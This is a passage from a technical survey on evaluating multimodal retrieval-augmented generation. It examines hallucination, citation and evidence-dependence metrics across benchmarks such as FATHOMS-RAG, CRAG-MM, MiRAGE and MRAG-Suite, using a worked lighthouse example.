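All the definitions so far sort claims. It takes less work to sort questions by where the gold evidence is and calculate a hallucination rate for each group. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) does this with 93 questions about eight AI research papers. Some questions need only text, some need a table, and some need an image. Others need a combination of these, from one paper or several.

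A program compares each answer with a list of required phrases. If the question asks for the three additive primary colours, the answer has to contain "red", "green" and "blue", and an answer with two of them scores 2/3. A separate classifier decides whether the answer is a statement or an abstention, such as "I cannot answer from the given context". It does this by finding the most similar answer in a small set of human-labelled examples. A statement that scores below 1 counts as a hallucination, and an abstention never does.

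This differs from an unsupported claim. An answer that gives only red and green counts as a hallucination even though everything in it may be true. Extra false claims do not lower the score. If the required phrases for the lighthouse were "red and white bands" and "1986", the answer would score 1 despite its false claim about a blue door. A correct answer recalled from training would also pass, even if the search had found nothing.

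Hildebrand and colleagues tested six open language models with two pipelines, one that retrieved only text and one that also used OCR and recovered the structure of tables. They also tested four commercial VLMs. The table gives the lowest and highest hallucination rates for each pipeline and for the VLMs.

| System | Text questions | Table questions | Image questions | Questions across several papers |
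|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only retrieval, six models | 23–48% | 38–85% | 36–86% | 50–80% |
| OCR and table recovery, six models | 16–48% | 31–69% | 14–50% | 40–80% |
| Four commercial VLMs | 6–10% | 8–23% | 14–36% | 40–60% |

Hildebrand and colleagues write that the text-only pipeline's hallucination rate regularly exceeded 60–80% on questions that needed more than plain text. On images, three of the six models were above 60%, at 64%, 64% and 86%. The smallest version of Gemma 3 had the highest rate on both images and tables, and was the only model above 60% on tables.

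The published rates are consistent with groups of only 14 image questions, 13 table questions and 31 text questions, so one image question changes the image rate by about seven points. A result of 9 out of 14, or 64%, is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 84%. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size, because 15 of the 16 systems had a higher rate on image questions than on text questions.

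The text-only results also show the main weakness of sorting by gold evidence, which is that the same formula can measure different faults. This pipeline discarded every figure and table before the search began, so the models never saw an image, and their image hallucination rate measures how often they answered anyway when the evidence was missing. The commercial VLMs can take images as input, so their rate may also include misread figures. An evaluator can distinguish these faults only by checking whether the gold image reached the model.

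The lower image rates in the second row may be partly due to skipping the search rather than to OCR. The OCR pipeline used information attached to each question to select the relevant documents, and gave the model up to 15,000 characters of their content. The text-only pipeline had to search for documents, and gave the model three chunks of about 1,000 characters each.

The classifier probably made the text-only pipeline look somewhat worse than it was. A reviewer checked 48 answers, three from each of the 16 systems, and generally agreed with the hallucination labels, rating them 4.53 out of 5 on average. Agreement was lowest for the text-only pipeline, at 3.94. In two of its 18 sampled answers, the classifier mistook a phrase like "the provided excerpt does not contain" for a factual claim and so counted a refusal as a possible hallucination.

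Sorting by gold evidence works best when the answer is in only one place. A request to describe the lighthouse needs both photographs and text, so c5 and c6 would go into a mixed group and wouldn't help measure the hallucination rate for images or text separately. In *FATHOMS-RAG*, 35 of the 93 questions are in the two mixed groups, including those on which the commercial VLMs had their highest hallucination rates.

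### Wrong answers and refusals

A low hallucination rate may come from good answers or from frequent refusals. With OCR, Llama 3.3 70B had a hallucination rate of 14% on the image questions, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the average correctness score was 36% for Llama and 86% for Gemini. Llama must therefore have declined to answer at least half of the image questions, while Gemini declined few or none. The results on conflicting evidence also showed the need to distinguish abstention from fabrication.

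CRAG-MM, a benchmark used in a 2025 competition, combines answers and refusals in one score while penalising errors. Its 5,000 images include 3,000 taken with smart glasses. As Chen and colleagues describe the scoring, a fully correct answer earns 1 point, a useful answer with minor errors earns 0.5, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong or hallucinated answer loses 1. The average over all questions is the truthfulness score:

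truthfulness = share correct + 0.5 × share acceptable − share wrong

An entry that answers 27.88% of the questions correctly, declines 9.62% and hallucinates on the remaining 62.50% has a truthfulness score of 27.88 − 62.50 = −34.62. A system that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher, at 0.

Under this rule, leaving aside partly correct answers, a system with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, for answering, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The entry in the example could reach 0 by keeping all its correct answers and declining slightly more than half of the questions it got wrong, or 34.62% of all the questions. If it instead withdrew half of its answers at random, it would lose half of its correct ones too, and its score would rise only to −17.31.

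Chen and colleagues designed their system around this penalty. The system generates one answer with the retrieved evidence and one without, then checks whether they agree. They found that these checks made the system too cautious, so it often replied "I don't know" when it had the right answer. They added another verification step to recover some of those answers. The system came third in the competition's first task.

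The size of the penalty is a judgement about how serious errors are. Losing a full point for a wrong answer may be too little for a question about an allergy and too much for one about a dog's breed. Systems that behave differently can also get the same score. A system that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, as does one that gets a tenth right, a tenth wrong and declines the rest. Reports therefore need to give the shares of correct, declined and wrong answers alongside the score.

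CRAG-MM's automatic scoring during the competition also covered only the first 75 tokens of each response, so a false claim near the end of a longer answer would not have lowered the score. The final ranking avoided this problem because people read the full responses of the top ten teams.

The truthfulness score does not separate images from text, and doing so would be difficult in this benchmark. An image search returns similar pictures with descriptions and other data. Chen and colleagues' system passes the written fields from these results to the VLM, along with the user's photograph. A fact found by matching pictures therefore reaches the model as text. If the fact is wrong, the error could come from the match, the written description or the model's reading of the user's photograph.

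It would be easier to divide the questions by whether they need information from outside the photograph. The same system uses a small language model to predict this before searching, but an evaluator could do it by hand and report the three shares for each group. Questions that the photograph alone can answer would give a fairly direct measure of visual errors. The other group would still mix failures to recognise the object with failures to find or report the facts about it, unless the evaluator also recorded whether the system identified the object correctly.

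## Whether cited images and passages support the claims attached to them

In the support table, a claim counts as supported if any of the six retrieved items supports it. When the model must cite its evidence, the judge checks only the items the model cites for that claim. This is closer to what a reader does, since few readers will search the whole collection for a better source when a cited photograph doesn't support the claim.

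The narrower check also gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. The judge in the earlier example wrongly reports support in 5% of neutral pairs, so an unsupported claim has a 26% chance of passing when checked against six items but only a 5% chance when checked against a single cited item. However, the judge misses contradictions in items the model did not cite, such as a ferry chunk that dates the automation to 1991 when the model cites only t1.

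### Citation precision and citation recall

Two common measures come from ALCE, a 2023 method for evaluating text that cites its sources. ALCE applies them to whole sentences, but they also work for claims:

- Citation recall = (claims that their cited items, taken together, support) / (all claims)
- Citation precision = (citations that help to support their claim) / (all citations)

Suppose the lighthouse answer states each claim in its own sentence, with these citations:

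| Claim | Cited items | Do they support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| c1: red and white bands | I1, t1 | Yes, each of them |
| c2: railed gallery | I1 | Yes |
| c3: cottage beside the tower | I2 | Yes |
| c4: automated in 1986 | I1 | No, I1 is neutral |
| c5: tallest on the coast | None | No |
| c6: blue cottage door | I2 | No, I2 contradicts it |

Citation recall is 3/6, because the cited items support three of the six claims (c1, c2 and c3). Citation precision is 4/6, because four of the six citations support their claims.

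This check catches the citation error in c4, where the model cited i1, a photograph of the right lighthouse that shows nothing about automation. Faithfulness (4/6) counts c4 because t1 supports it, but citation recall does not because the model did not cite t1 for it. The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of claims that have support in the retrieved items but do not cite it. Correcting c4 takes only a new citation, while c5 and c6 need a different claim or more evidence.

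Citation recall alone would reward a model for citing everything. If the answer cited all six items after every claim, recall would rise to 4/6, but precision would fall to 5/36, or 14%, because only five cells in the support table contain an S.

### How CiteF1 works

MiRAGE, the framework that includes InfoF1, has a separate citation score called CiteF1. Martin and colleagues calculate it as follows:

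1. Split each sentence of the answer into claims, and give every claim all the citations in its sentence.
2. Calculate CiteP, the share of claims that their cited items support.
3. For each claim on a reference list, find the documents that support it on their own.
4. Find the sentences in the answer that cite any of those documents, and check whether one of them states the reference claim. CiteR is the share of reference claims that pass.
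5. Take the harmonic mean of CiteP and CiteR.

CiteP is a precision score in MiRAGE but corresponds to ALCE's citation recall. For the lighthouse answer it is 3/6. CiteR uses the earlier reference list: the bands, the cottage, the automation, the opening year and the granite walls. The answer states the first two with valid citations. It also states the automation date, but it cites I1 when only t1 supports the date. CiteR is therefore 2/5, and CiteF1 is 0.44, compared with an InfoF1 of 0.63.

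The scores depend on how the model groups claims into sentences. If it had joined c1 and c4 into one sentence citing I1 and t1, both citations would apply to both claims, and c4 would pass. CiteP would rise to 4/6, CiteR to 3/5 and CiteF1 to 0.63, even though the facts and cited items would be the same.

CiteF1 also does not penalize unnecessary citations. Extra sources can only help a claim pass CiteP, and CiteR uses the best match among the cited documents. An answer that cited all six items after every sentence would also score 0.63. Evaluators who use CiteF1 should therefore also report ALCE's citation precision.

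### MiRAGE against ALCE, ARGUE and RAGAs

Martin and colleagues compared MiRAGE with three text-based methods they had adapted to video. ALCE checks a sentence against all its cited sources together, while ARGUE checks it against each source separately. RAGAs measures whether the retrieved material supports the answer and how much of that material the question needs, but it does not check citations.

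The unit being judged matters when a sentence makes several claims. Suppose the answer said, "The tower has a railed gallery, and a cottage stands beside it," and cited I1 and I2. Neither photograph supports the whole sentence, so both citations fail ARGUE's test. The sentence passes ALCE's test because the photographs support it together. But if the sentence also mentioned the blue door, all of it would fail under ALCE, while only the claim about the door would fail under MiRAGE.

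The table shows how well each measure's ranking of systems agreed with the human ranking, on the same −1 to 1 scale as before.

| Measure | Text reports | Articles about videos |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGE, CiteP | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| ARGUE, sentence support | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| ALCE, citation quality | Not reported | −0.09 |
| RAGAs, context relevance | Not reported | 0.03 |

The text result is good evidence for checking claims instead of sentences, but the video result is much weaker. It comes from the same ten-topic test as the earlier InfoP results, and random rankings of the three versions would produce an average of 0.27 or more roughly one time in eight. Martin and colleagues describe MiRAGE as the only method with positive agreement on video, but RAGAs also has positive agreement, at 0.03, though that is close to zero.

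The human annotators for the videos also did not test citations. They checked each claim against all the relevant videos, regardless of which ones the article cited. They could therefore accept a claim that cited the wrong video, even though it correctly failed CiteP. This may be one reason CiteP's agreement with the annotators, at 0.73, was lower than InfoP's.

### Citing a moment in a video or recording

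*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MuRGAt, a benchmark in which a model receives a question with video, audio or figures and has to cite a type of source and a time range, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. Without a time range, a citation to an hour-long video leaves most of the checking to the reader.

Only sentences that someone could check by watching or listening need a citation. The scoring first removes steps of reasoning, such as a sentence that begins "Therefore" and draws a conclusion. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims and calculates three quantities:

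- Coverage is the share of checkable sentences with at least one citation.
- Attribution is the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall, calculated only for claims with citations.
- MuRGAt-Score is coverage × attribution.

Coverage here means the share of claims that have a citation, not the share of retrieved items that support a claim. For the lighthouse answer, coverage is 5/6 because c5 has no citation. Precision is 4/6, recall is now 3/5, and attribution is 0.63, so the final score is 0.53.

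Wan and colleagues describe a useful citation as one that is strictly necessary for the claim, but their formula counts any citation that supports the claim on its own. For c1, I1 and t1 are each sufficient, so neither is necessary, and requiring necessity would lower precision from 4/6 to 2/6. The formula fails when an image and a text chunk support a claim only together, because it counts neither. Accepting a citation that passes either test would handle both cases.

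The main experiment used two sets of questions. WorldSense is mostly about recognising what happens in a video, while Video-MMMU requires more reasoning and often involves plots. Wan and colleagues tested each model both citing evidence while answering and adding citations afterwards.

| Model and method | WorldSense: score | WorldSense: correct answers | Video-MMMU: score | Video-MMMU: correct answers |
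|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, while answering | 64.4 | 66.2% | 56.9 | 86.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, afterwards | 69.2 | 67.0% | 44.1 | 86.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, while answering | 51.7 | 70.0% | 41.8 | 86.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, afterwards | 65.2 | 71.4% | 36.9 | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct, afterwards | 69.4 | 50.0% | 42.3 | 53.0% |

Answer accuracy is a poor indicator of citation quality. The two Gemini models answered the same share of Video-MMMU questions correctly while citing, but their citation scores differed by 15 points. Qwen3-VL-Instruct had the highest citation score on WorldSense, although it answered only half the questions correctly and cannot process audio. Models without audio input still cited audio, in up to 31.6% of their citations.

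Adding citations after the answer was written helped on WorldSense mainly because more sentences received one. Gemini-3-Pro's coverage rose from 78.3% to 97.0%, while its attribution rose only from 64.9% to 67.1%. On Video-MMMU, its attribution fell from 67.3% to 43.7%. Wan and colleagues found that this method tends to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary segments.

Improving citations can also lower accuracy. When Gemini-3-Flash followed a structured program for finding evidence, its WorldSense score rose by an average of 9.6 points, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

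An automatic judge produced all these scores. On 80 responses that people had also scored, its overall scores correlated with theirs at 0.86. The correlation was 0.97 for coverage, but only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall. The judge is much better at measuring how many sentences have citations than at deciding whether those citations are right.

### From whole pages to visual elements

Larger units make citations easier to get right but less useful. If the system had stored all six lighthouse items as one illustrated page and cited it after every claim, c4 would pass, and both citation precision and citation recall would be 4/6. But a reader checking the automation date would have to look through three photographs and three passages. Drawing a box around the relevant part of an image avoids this kind of search. For c2, the box would contain only the gallery, so a reader could easily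 see whether it has a railing.

In *From Scenes to Elements*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use visual elements such as pediments and windows as the unit of evidence. They collected 1,422 photographs of 71 landmarks in Macau, and annotators marked which elements each one showed. The average photograph shows only 34% of its landmark's listed elements, so an accurate description of the landmark may include things the picture doesn't show.

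Their system, GranuRAG, uses an object detector to find regions of interest, and a VLM matches each region to a written description of an element. The model that writes the answer then receives the descriptions of the matched elements only. Chen and colleagues compared three settings:

- A: the model receives the photograph and the landmark's full list of elements.
- B: the model receives the same material and a prompt to reason step by step.
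- C: the model receives the photograph and only the elements that GranuRAG matched.

Attribution precision is the share of elements cited in the answer that are on the system's list of visible elements. Attribution recall is the share of that list that the answer cites. The unsupported claim rate is the share of sentences that no element supports. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small VLM, were:

| Setting | Attribution precision | Attribution recall | Unsupported claim rate |
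|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The prompt alone lowered the unsupported rate from 0.94 to 0.78, a larger drop than adding GranuRAG's matching produced. The best result for any model was 0.53, for Qwen-VL-Max in setting C, which still left more than half the sentences without support from an element.

The high precision in setting C (0.92) mostly shows that the model kept to what it received, because it received only the elements that the system itself had predicted to be visible. In a separate check against the human labels, Qwen3-VL-8B detected elements with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.49. A citation could therefore count as correct even if the photograph does not show the element.

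The unsupported claim rate probably overstates the problem. In setting C, the model also receives general information about the landmark, including its architectural style and period. This information supports a sentence that accurately repeats the period, but the sentence would count as unsupported because it is not about any element.

### Choosing the right images and passages

Comparing the cited items with gold evidence takes less work than judging claims. Dong, Chang and colleagues do this in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering*, using MMDocRAG, a set of 4,055 questions about 222 long documents. In the main test, the model receives 12 passages and 8 images, including tables and charts. On average, fewer than three of the 20 items are gold. The model must insert the images it needs into its answer and cite passages by number.

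For each kind of item, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, both compare the gold items with the items the model selected, not with the search results. A gold item therefore counts as correct even if the model attaches it to the wrong claim. If I1 were gold for the lighthouse question, citing it for the automation date would not lower the score. A language model separately rates the quality of the citations from 0 to 5.

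GPT-4.1 had the highest overall F1, at 70.2, with 80.7 for images and 52.0 for text. Dong and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the two, but the unweighted average is 66.4, so the calculation must weight them differently. The text task was also harder. About 20% of the images in the benchmark are gold, compared with about 10% of the passages, so a model that selected everything would have an F1 of about 33 for images and 17 for text.

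The overall score can hide a severe loss in one kind of evidence. Training on MMDocRAG's examples had this effect on InternVL3-8B, a small VLM:

| | Image F1 | Text F1 | Text recall | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.7 | 34.4 | 46.5% | 37.0 |
| After training | 71.7 | 14.4 | 8.2% | 58.8 |

The overall score rose by more than 20 points while the model almost stopped citing the passages it needed. The other models trained this way also ended with low text recall, between 1.4% and 23.4%.

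These tests guarantee that the gold items are among the 20 items the model receives. When GPT-4.1 instead received the results of an ordinary search, which found 71.0% of the gold items, its overall F1 fell to 54.4. To measure how well a model cites, an evaluator therefore has to separate the model's mistakes from the search's.

### Reading citations from a model's attention

All the methods so far use citations that a model writes out. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives citations from attention, the weights a model assigns to earlier parts of its input as it processes each new word. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and only a few are useful for locating evidence.

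Tran and colleagues found those heads using 90 examples with known evidence. They ran the model on each document twice, once as is and once with the evidence replaced by material of the same size from another document. A head scored highly if its attention to the evidence's location dropped after the swap, which suggests that it responds to the content and not just the position. They kept the eight highest-scoring of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL.

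The method produces citations by running the model once on the document, the question and a finished answer. It averages the attention of the eight heads over each image and each 144-token stretch of text. It then cites the highest-scoring stretch of text and any image that scores at least 80% as high as the best image. Text and images each have a minimum score for citation. These citations may not reflect what produced the answer.

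The table gives F1 scores on 608 questions whose gold evidence is a passage, an image or both.

| Method | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, asked for its evidence | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL, attention | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL, attention after a search | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for its evidence | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4, asked after a search, with captions for images | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

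Citations picked using a model's attention were better than those the same model gave when asked, and took about 2 seconds per question instead of 16. The attention method was especially good at finding images, where it also outperformed GPT-5.4. However, it works only for models whose internal weights are available, which excludes GPT-5.4.

Some of the citations scored as errors may be valid. Seven of the 15 lowest-scoring questions involved nearly identical figures. In one case, the method cited the English version of a poster and lost all credit because the gold evidence was the Spanish version. A judge that checked whether the cited poster supported the claim would probably have accepted either version.

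When a question needs both an image and a passage, their support scores have to be combined. When Tran and colleagues built their benchmark, they had a model rate whether the image and the text each supported the answer, and told it to base the rating on the weaker of the two. An average would let good text make up for an image that doesn't support the answer, such as a picture of a product's packaging alongside an answer about a biological process.

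They used this rule only to select questions. Their F1 score averages over citations, so one kind of evidence can compensate for the other. If a question has one gold passage and one gold image, a method that cites only the right passage has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. Some questions have more than one gold image, which lowers this method's F1 to about 0.61 across the benchmark. A method that ignored every image could therefore score slightly higher than the attention method's 0.60 on questions meant to require both images and text. Scoring each answer by the weaker of its image and text results would give the method that ignored images a score of 0.

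## Whether the answer depended on the evidence that supports it

Text chunk t1 supports claim c4, that the lighthouse was automated in 1986, but the model might have learned the year in training or found it in a photograph's caption. The judge would give t1 the same label whether or not the model used it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

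Models can often answer questions about images without seeing them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and asked four VLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, the same questions. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. It outscored both radiologists and the leading VLMs on new questions from that benchmark.

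Seeing the image helps much more in some subjects than in others. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. An evaluator therefore needs to test for prior knowledge on the specific questions being used, since a figure from another benchmark is a poor guide to them.

### What the self-knowledge measure counts

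Ji and Ng intend the self-knowledge measure in *MRAG-Suite* to capture supported claims that did not rely on retrieval, but their formula always gives zero because every supported claim has a retrieved item that supports it.

The formula is only part of the problem. If the model knew the date in c4 before it read t1, c4 still counts as supported by an item, and the measure cannot distinguish it from a claim that depended on the evidence.

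The original version by Ru and colleagues is the share of all claims that are correct but unsupported, which can be above zero. The reference list used earlier for InfoR includes c1, c3 and c4, and all three have support, so the score is 0/6. If the search had missed t1, c4 would have been correct but unsupported and the score would have been 1/6, although the model's prior knowledge would have been the same. This version therefore detects prior knowledge only where the evidence is missing.

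Ru and colleagues also define context utilization, which measures what share of the reference claims supported by the retrieved text appear in the answer. If images also count as support, the lighthouse answer scores 3/3. A model that ignored all six items and wrote the same answer from memory would also score 3/3.

### Removing, swapping and editing evidence

An evaluator can test whether an answer depended on an item by changing what the model receives. The table shows four such tests for c4.

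| Change | If the model still writes "1986" | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Remove t1 | It did not need t1 | t1 made a difference, or the gap disrupted the model |
| Swap t1 for a distractor | It did not need t1 | t1 made a difference, or the distractor misled the model |
| Change the year in t1 to 1991 | t1 did not decide the year | If it writes "1991", t1 can decide the year |
| Supply only the images | It did not need the text | The images and its own knowledge were not enough |

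Removing items one at a time can miss a claim's dependence on evidence that appears in two items. Both I1 and t1 support c1, the claim about the red and white bands, so the model would probably still make c1 if only one of them were removed. To test whether c1 depended on retrieval at all, an evaluator has to remove both.

Removal and editing can also give opposite results for the same claim. Suppose the model has memorized the date but follows a retrieved document when the two conflict. It will still write "1986" when t1 is removed, but it will write "1991" when t1 is edited to give that date. The model therefore did not need t1, although t1 could have overridden the memorized date. Neither result settles whether the original answer came from t1 or from memory, and if each was sufficient on its own, there may be no single source.

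Photographs are harder to edit than text, but several recent tests use edited ones. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) changes a picture so that it violates an expectation, then sorts the model's answers into correct, biased and other. "Biased" answers follow the expectation despite the visible change, so they are direct evidence that the model relied on prior knowledge. The test also asks about the unedited picture, because if a model cannot answer that question, its answers about the edited picture reveal little.

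When an edit deletes an object from an image, the answer options need to include one that fits the edited image. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), one question asks what a woman is pushing, and the edit removes her stroller. When the options included "none", the VLM Qwen3.5-9B switched from "stroller" to "none". The main analysis kept the original four options, none of which lets a model indicate that the stroller is missing.

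An unchanged answer is not always a fault either. The scoring instructions in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) allow one if enough other evidence remains in the picture. For example, if someone painted out half of the bands on the tower in I1, the model would still be right to call the tower banded.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) points out that removing a whole photograph shows only that the model is sensitive to the image. Its method instead hides the part that contains the evidence and compares the effect with that of hiding matched parts that don't contain it. For c2, about the railed gallery, an evaluator could cover the gallery in one copy of I1 and a similar-sized patch of sky in another. If the model drops the claim in both cases, it is probably reacting to the covering itself.

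Tests that supply only the text or only the images also need a run with no evidence as a baseline. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 49.8% with the correct texts alone and 24.3% without retrieval, so the texts account for only about half of the 49.8%.

### Unusual inputs and missing baselines

The main objection to removing the evidence is that it gives the model an unusual input, which may itself change the model's behaviour. The results of Asadi and colleagues support this worry. On average, their VLMs confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. When the models were told that there was no image and asked for a best guess, accuracy fell markedly. Accuracy without the image therefore has at least two values, depending on what the model is told.

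Substituting another image leaves the input in its normal form, but does not by itself make models more cautious. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 VLMs with related, unrelated, and blank or noisy images. The models answered confidently without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

In a retrieval system, the next result in the ranking is a fairly natural substitute. If the fourth-ranked text chunk replaces t1, the model receives what it would have received if the collection had never contained t1. The objection is much weaker here because real searches often miss useful documents.

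Even a clean comparison supports only an inference about whether a model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each VLM's responses with and without the image, but treats the result as a proxy because the output alone cannot show whether the model relied on an image that was present. A model may use the image when it is present and still guess the same answer when it is absent.

Every such test also needs a baseline in which nothing changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* how misleading the raw numbers can be. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five text passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, left the originally cited passage in place, and ran the model again.

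The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of the claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall, although the test could have missed differences below about seven points.

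In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time. In the control, without the planted words, it cited the passage 100% of the time because they had chosen a passage it already cited, so the high rate does not show that the planted words attracted citations.

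They conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which slightly overstates what the test shows. If a citation moves after matching words are planted, then matching words can attract it, but the original citation may still have pointed to the passage the model used. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage, either.

### The three retrieval conditions in MRAG-Suite

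Ji and Ng run a substitution test on whole sets of questions. Each model answers with distractors only, with gold evidence plus distractors, and with gold evidence only. They report the percentage of short answers that are correct, using exact match where possible.

| Questions and model | Distractors only | Gold plus distractors | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.9 | 33.8 | 41.4 |
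| Plots, Phi-4 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 32.1 |
| MRAG-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.9 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| MRAG-Bench, Phi-4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 27.9 |

On technical plots, Qwen could answer few questions without the right plot. Its score rose 28 points when the plot was included and another 8 when the distractors were removed. Most of its correct answers on these questions must therefore have depended on the gold evidence.

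On MRAG-Bench, which asks about photographs of animals and objects, the gold images made no difference to Qwen's score. The three scores fit several explanations. Qwen may have been able to answer from its training or from the photograph that comes with the question. The distractors, chosen to resemble the gold images, may also have shown the same useful details. Or Qwen may have been unable to use the gold images, in which case better retrieval would not help.

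Phi-4, by contrast, gained almost nothing from gold evidence mixed with distractors, but about 26 points on both sets when it received gold evidence alone. Because every condition included retrieved items, it is unclear how much of that gain came from the gold images and how much from removing the distractors.

Ji and Ng write that scores with both gold evidence and distractors lie between the scores with only one of them. In the full results, which cover six models and eight sets of questions, scores rise from distractors only, to both, to gold evidence only in just 17 of 48 cases. Many of the exceptions are smaller than one point, but on WebQA the VLM Pixtral scored 25.6 with distractors only, 25.3 with both and 0.9 with gold evidence only. That looks more like a fault in the run than an effect of the evidence.

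Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 59.4% of MRAG-Bench questions correctly with no retrieved image, 64.8% with one gold image and 70.0% with five. Gold images helped this model, so the questions alone don't explain the flat result for Qwen2.5-VL. But Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85% of its best accuracy without any retrieved image. Adding one image that a CLIP search picked from a mixture of gold and other images lowered its accuracy from 59.4% to 57.8%. A test that compared gold images only with poor search results would therefore have overstated the value of the gold images.

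### Answers that leak through captions and prose

A model can answer a visual question without looking at the image by using prior knowledge or the text that accompanies the image. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (July 2026) measured the effect of accompanying text in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*. They had a language model write two sets of 35 questions about the figures and tables in 1,000 pages of scientific documents, one from the captions and the other, called pixel-only, from the pictures themselves. A program then checked that the pixel-only answers did not appear in the captions or the retrievable text. Four VLMs answered both sets.

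| | Questions written from captions | Pixel-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that appear in the caption | 25 of 34 | 0 of 35 |
| Accuracy with text only | 14.3–20.0% | 0% |
| Accuracy with images added | 25.7–37.1% | 5.7–11.4% |

Reporting only the 37.1% would greatly overstate the images' contribution, because the same model scored 20.0% with text alone. Subtracting the text-only score shows that adding images gains 9 to 17 points on the caption-based questions and 6 to 11 points on the pixel-only ones. The two question types differ much less in these gains than in their raw scores.

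The remaining difference may not be due to leakage. Twenty-three of the pixel-only questions ask for a value from a table cell, but only one of the caption-based questions does. Picking out a single number in a picture of a table is difficult, so the pixel-only set is probably harder as well as less prone to leakage.

The low pixel-only scores are also limited evidence of how well the VLMs interpret images, because the search usually gave them the wrong image. Each model received only the top-ranked image, which was the gold image for just 8 of the 35 questions (Recall@1 of 0.229). The models answered between two and four questions correctly.

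Checking the text for answers does not rule out prior knowledge. Jonah and colleagues also wrote 35 questions about figures in 100 published computer science papers. Five could be answered from the captions and another four from the papers' prose. Of the remaining 26, the models answered two or three correctly from text alone, and between none and two with images added. These numbers are too small to show that images lowered accuracy, but they give no sign that images helped.

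For questions about text, the same study splits the results by whether the search found all the gold evidence, a check that needs no extra runs. When some of that evidence was missing, the models answered none of the questions that combined passages from one of the scientific pages, 58% of those that spanned several computer science papers, and 71% of the Wikipedia questions that compare two named things. Guessing between two names could explain much of the 71%, and partial evidence may have been enough for some questions, but none of these answers can count as a success based on complete evidence.

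### Information gain

The tests so far record whether an answer changed. A model's probabilities can shift without changing the answer, and two recent measures try to capture how much an item moves them. Luo and colleagues start from information gain. For a question *q*, a retrieved item *c* and the possible answers *Y*:

Utility(*c*) = D_KL( P(*Y* | *c*, *q*) ‖ P(*Y* | *q*) )

P(*Y* | *q*) is the model's probability for each answer without the item, and P(*Y* | *c*, *q*) is its probability with it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the item changes these probabilities. It is the sum, over all answers, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

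Suppose the only possible automation dates are 1986 and 1991. Without t1 the model gives 1986 a probability of 0.1, and with t1 it gives 0.9:

Utility(t1) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

If the model had already given 1986 a probability of 0.9 and t1 left it there, the utility would be 0. The support label for t1 would be the same in both cases, so utility adds a measure of how much the evidence changed the model's probabilities. It does not show whether the change was an improvement. A misprinted chunk that lowered a well-informed model's probability for the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.1 would also score 1.76. Luo and colleagues exclude such items by assuming that the evidence they analyze does no harm.

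They also do not compute this quantity in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. They ask a small VLM "Is this evidence helpful for answering the query?" and rank the images by its raw score for the word "True". They prove that ranking by the probability of helpfulness gives the same order as ranking by information gain, if more helpful evidence changes the answer more. But that probability also depends on the score for "False", which their ranking does not use.

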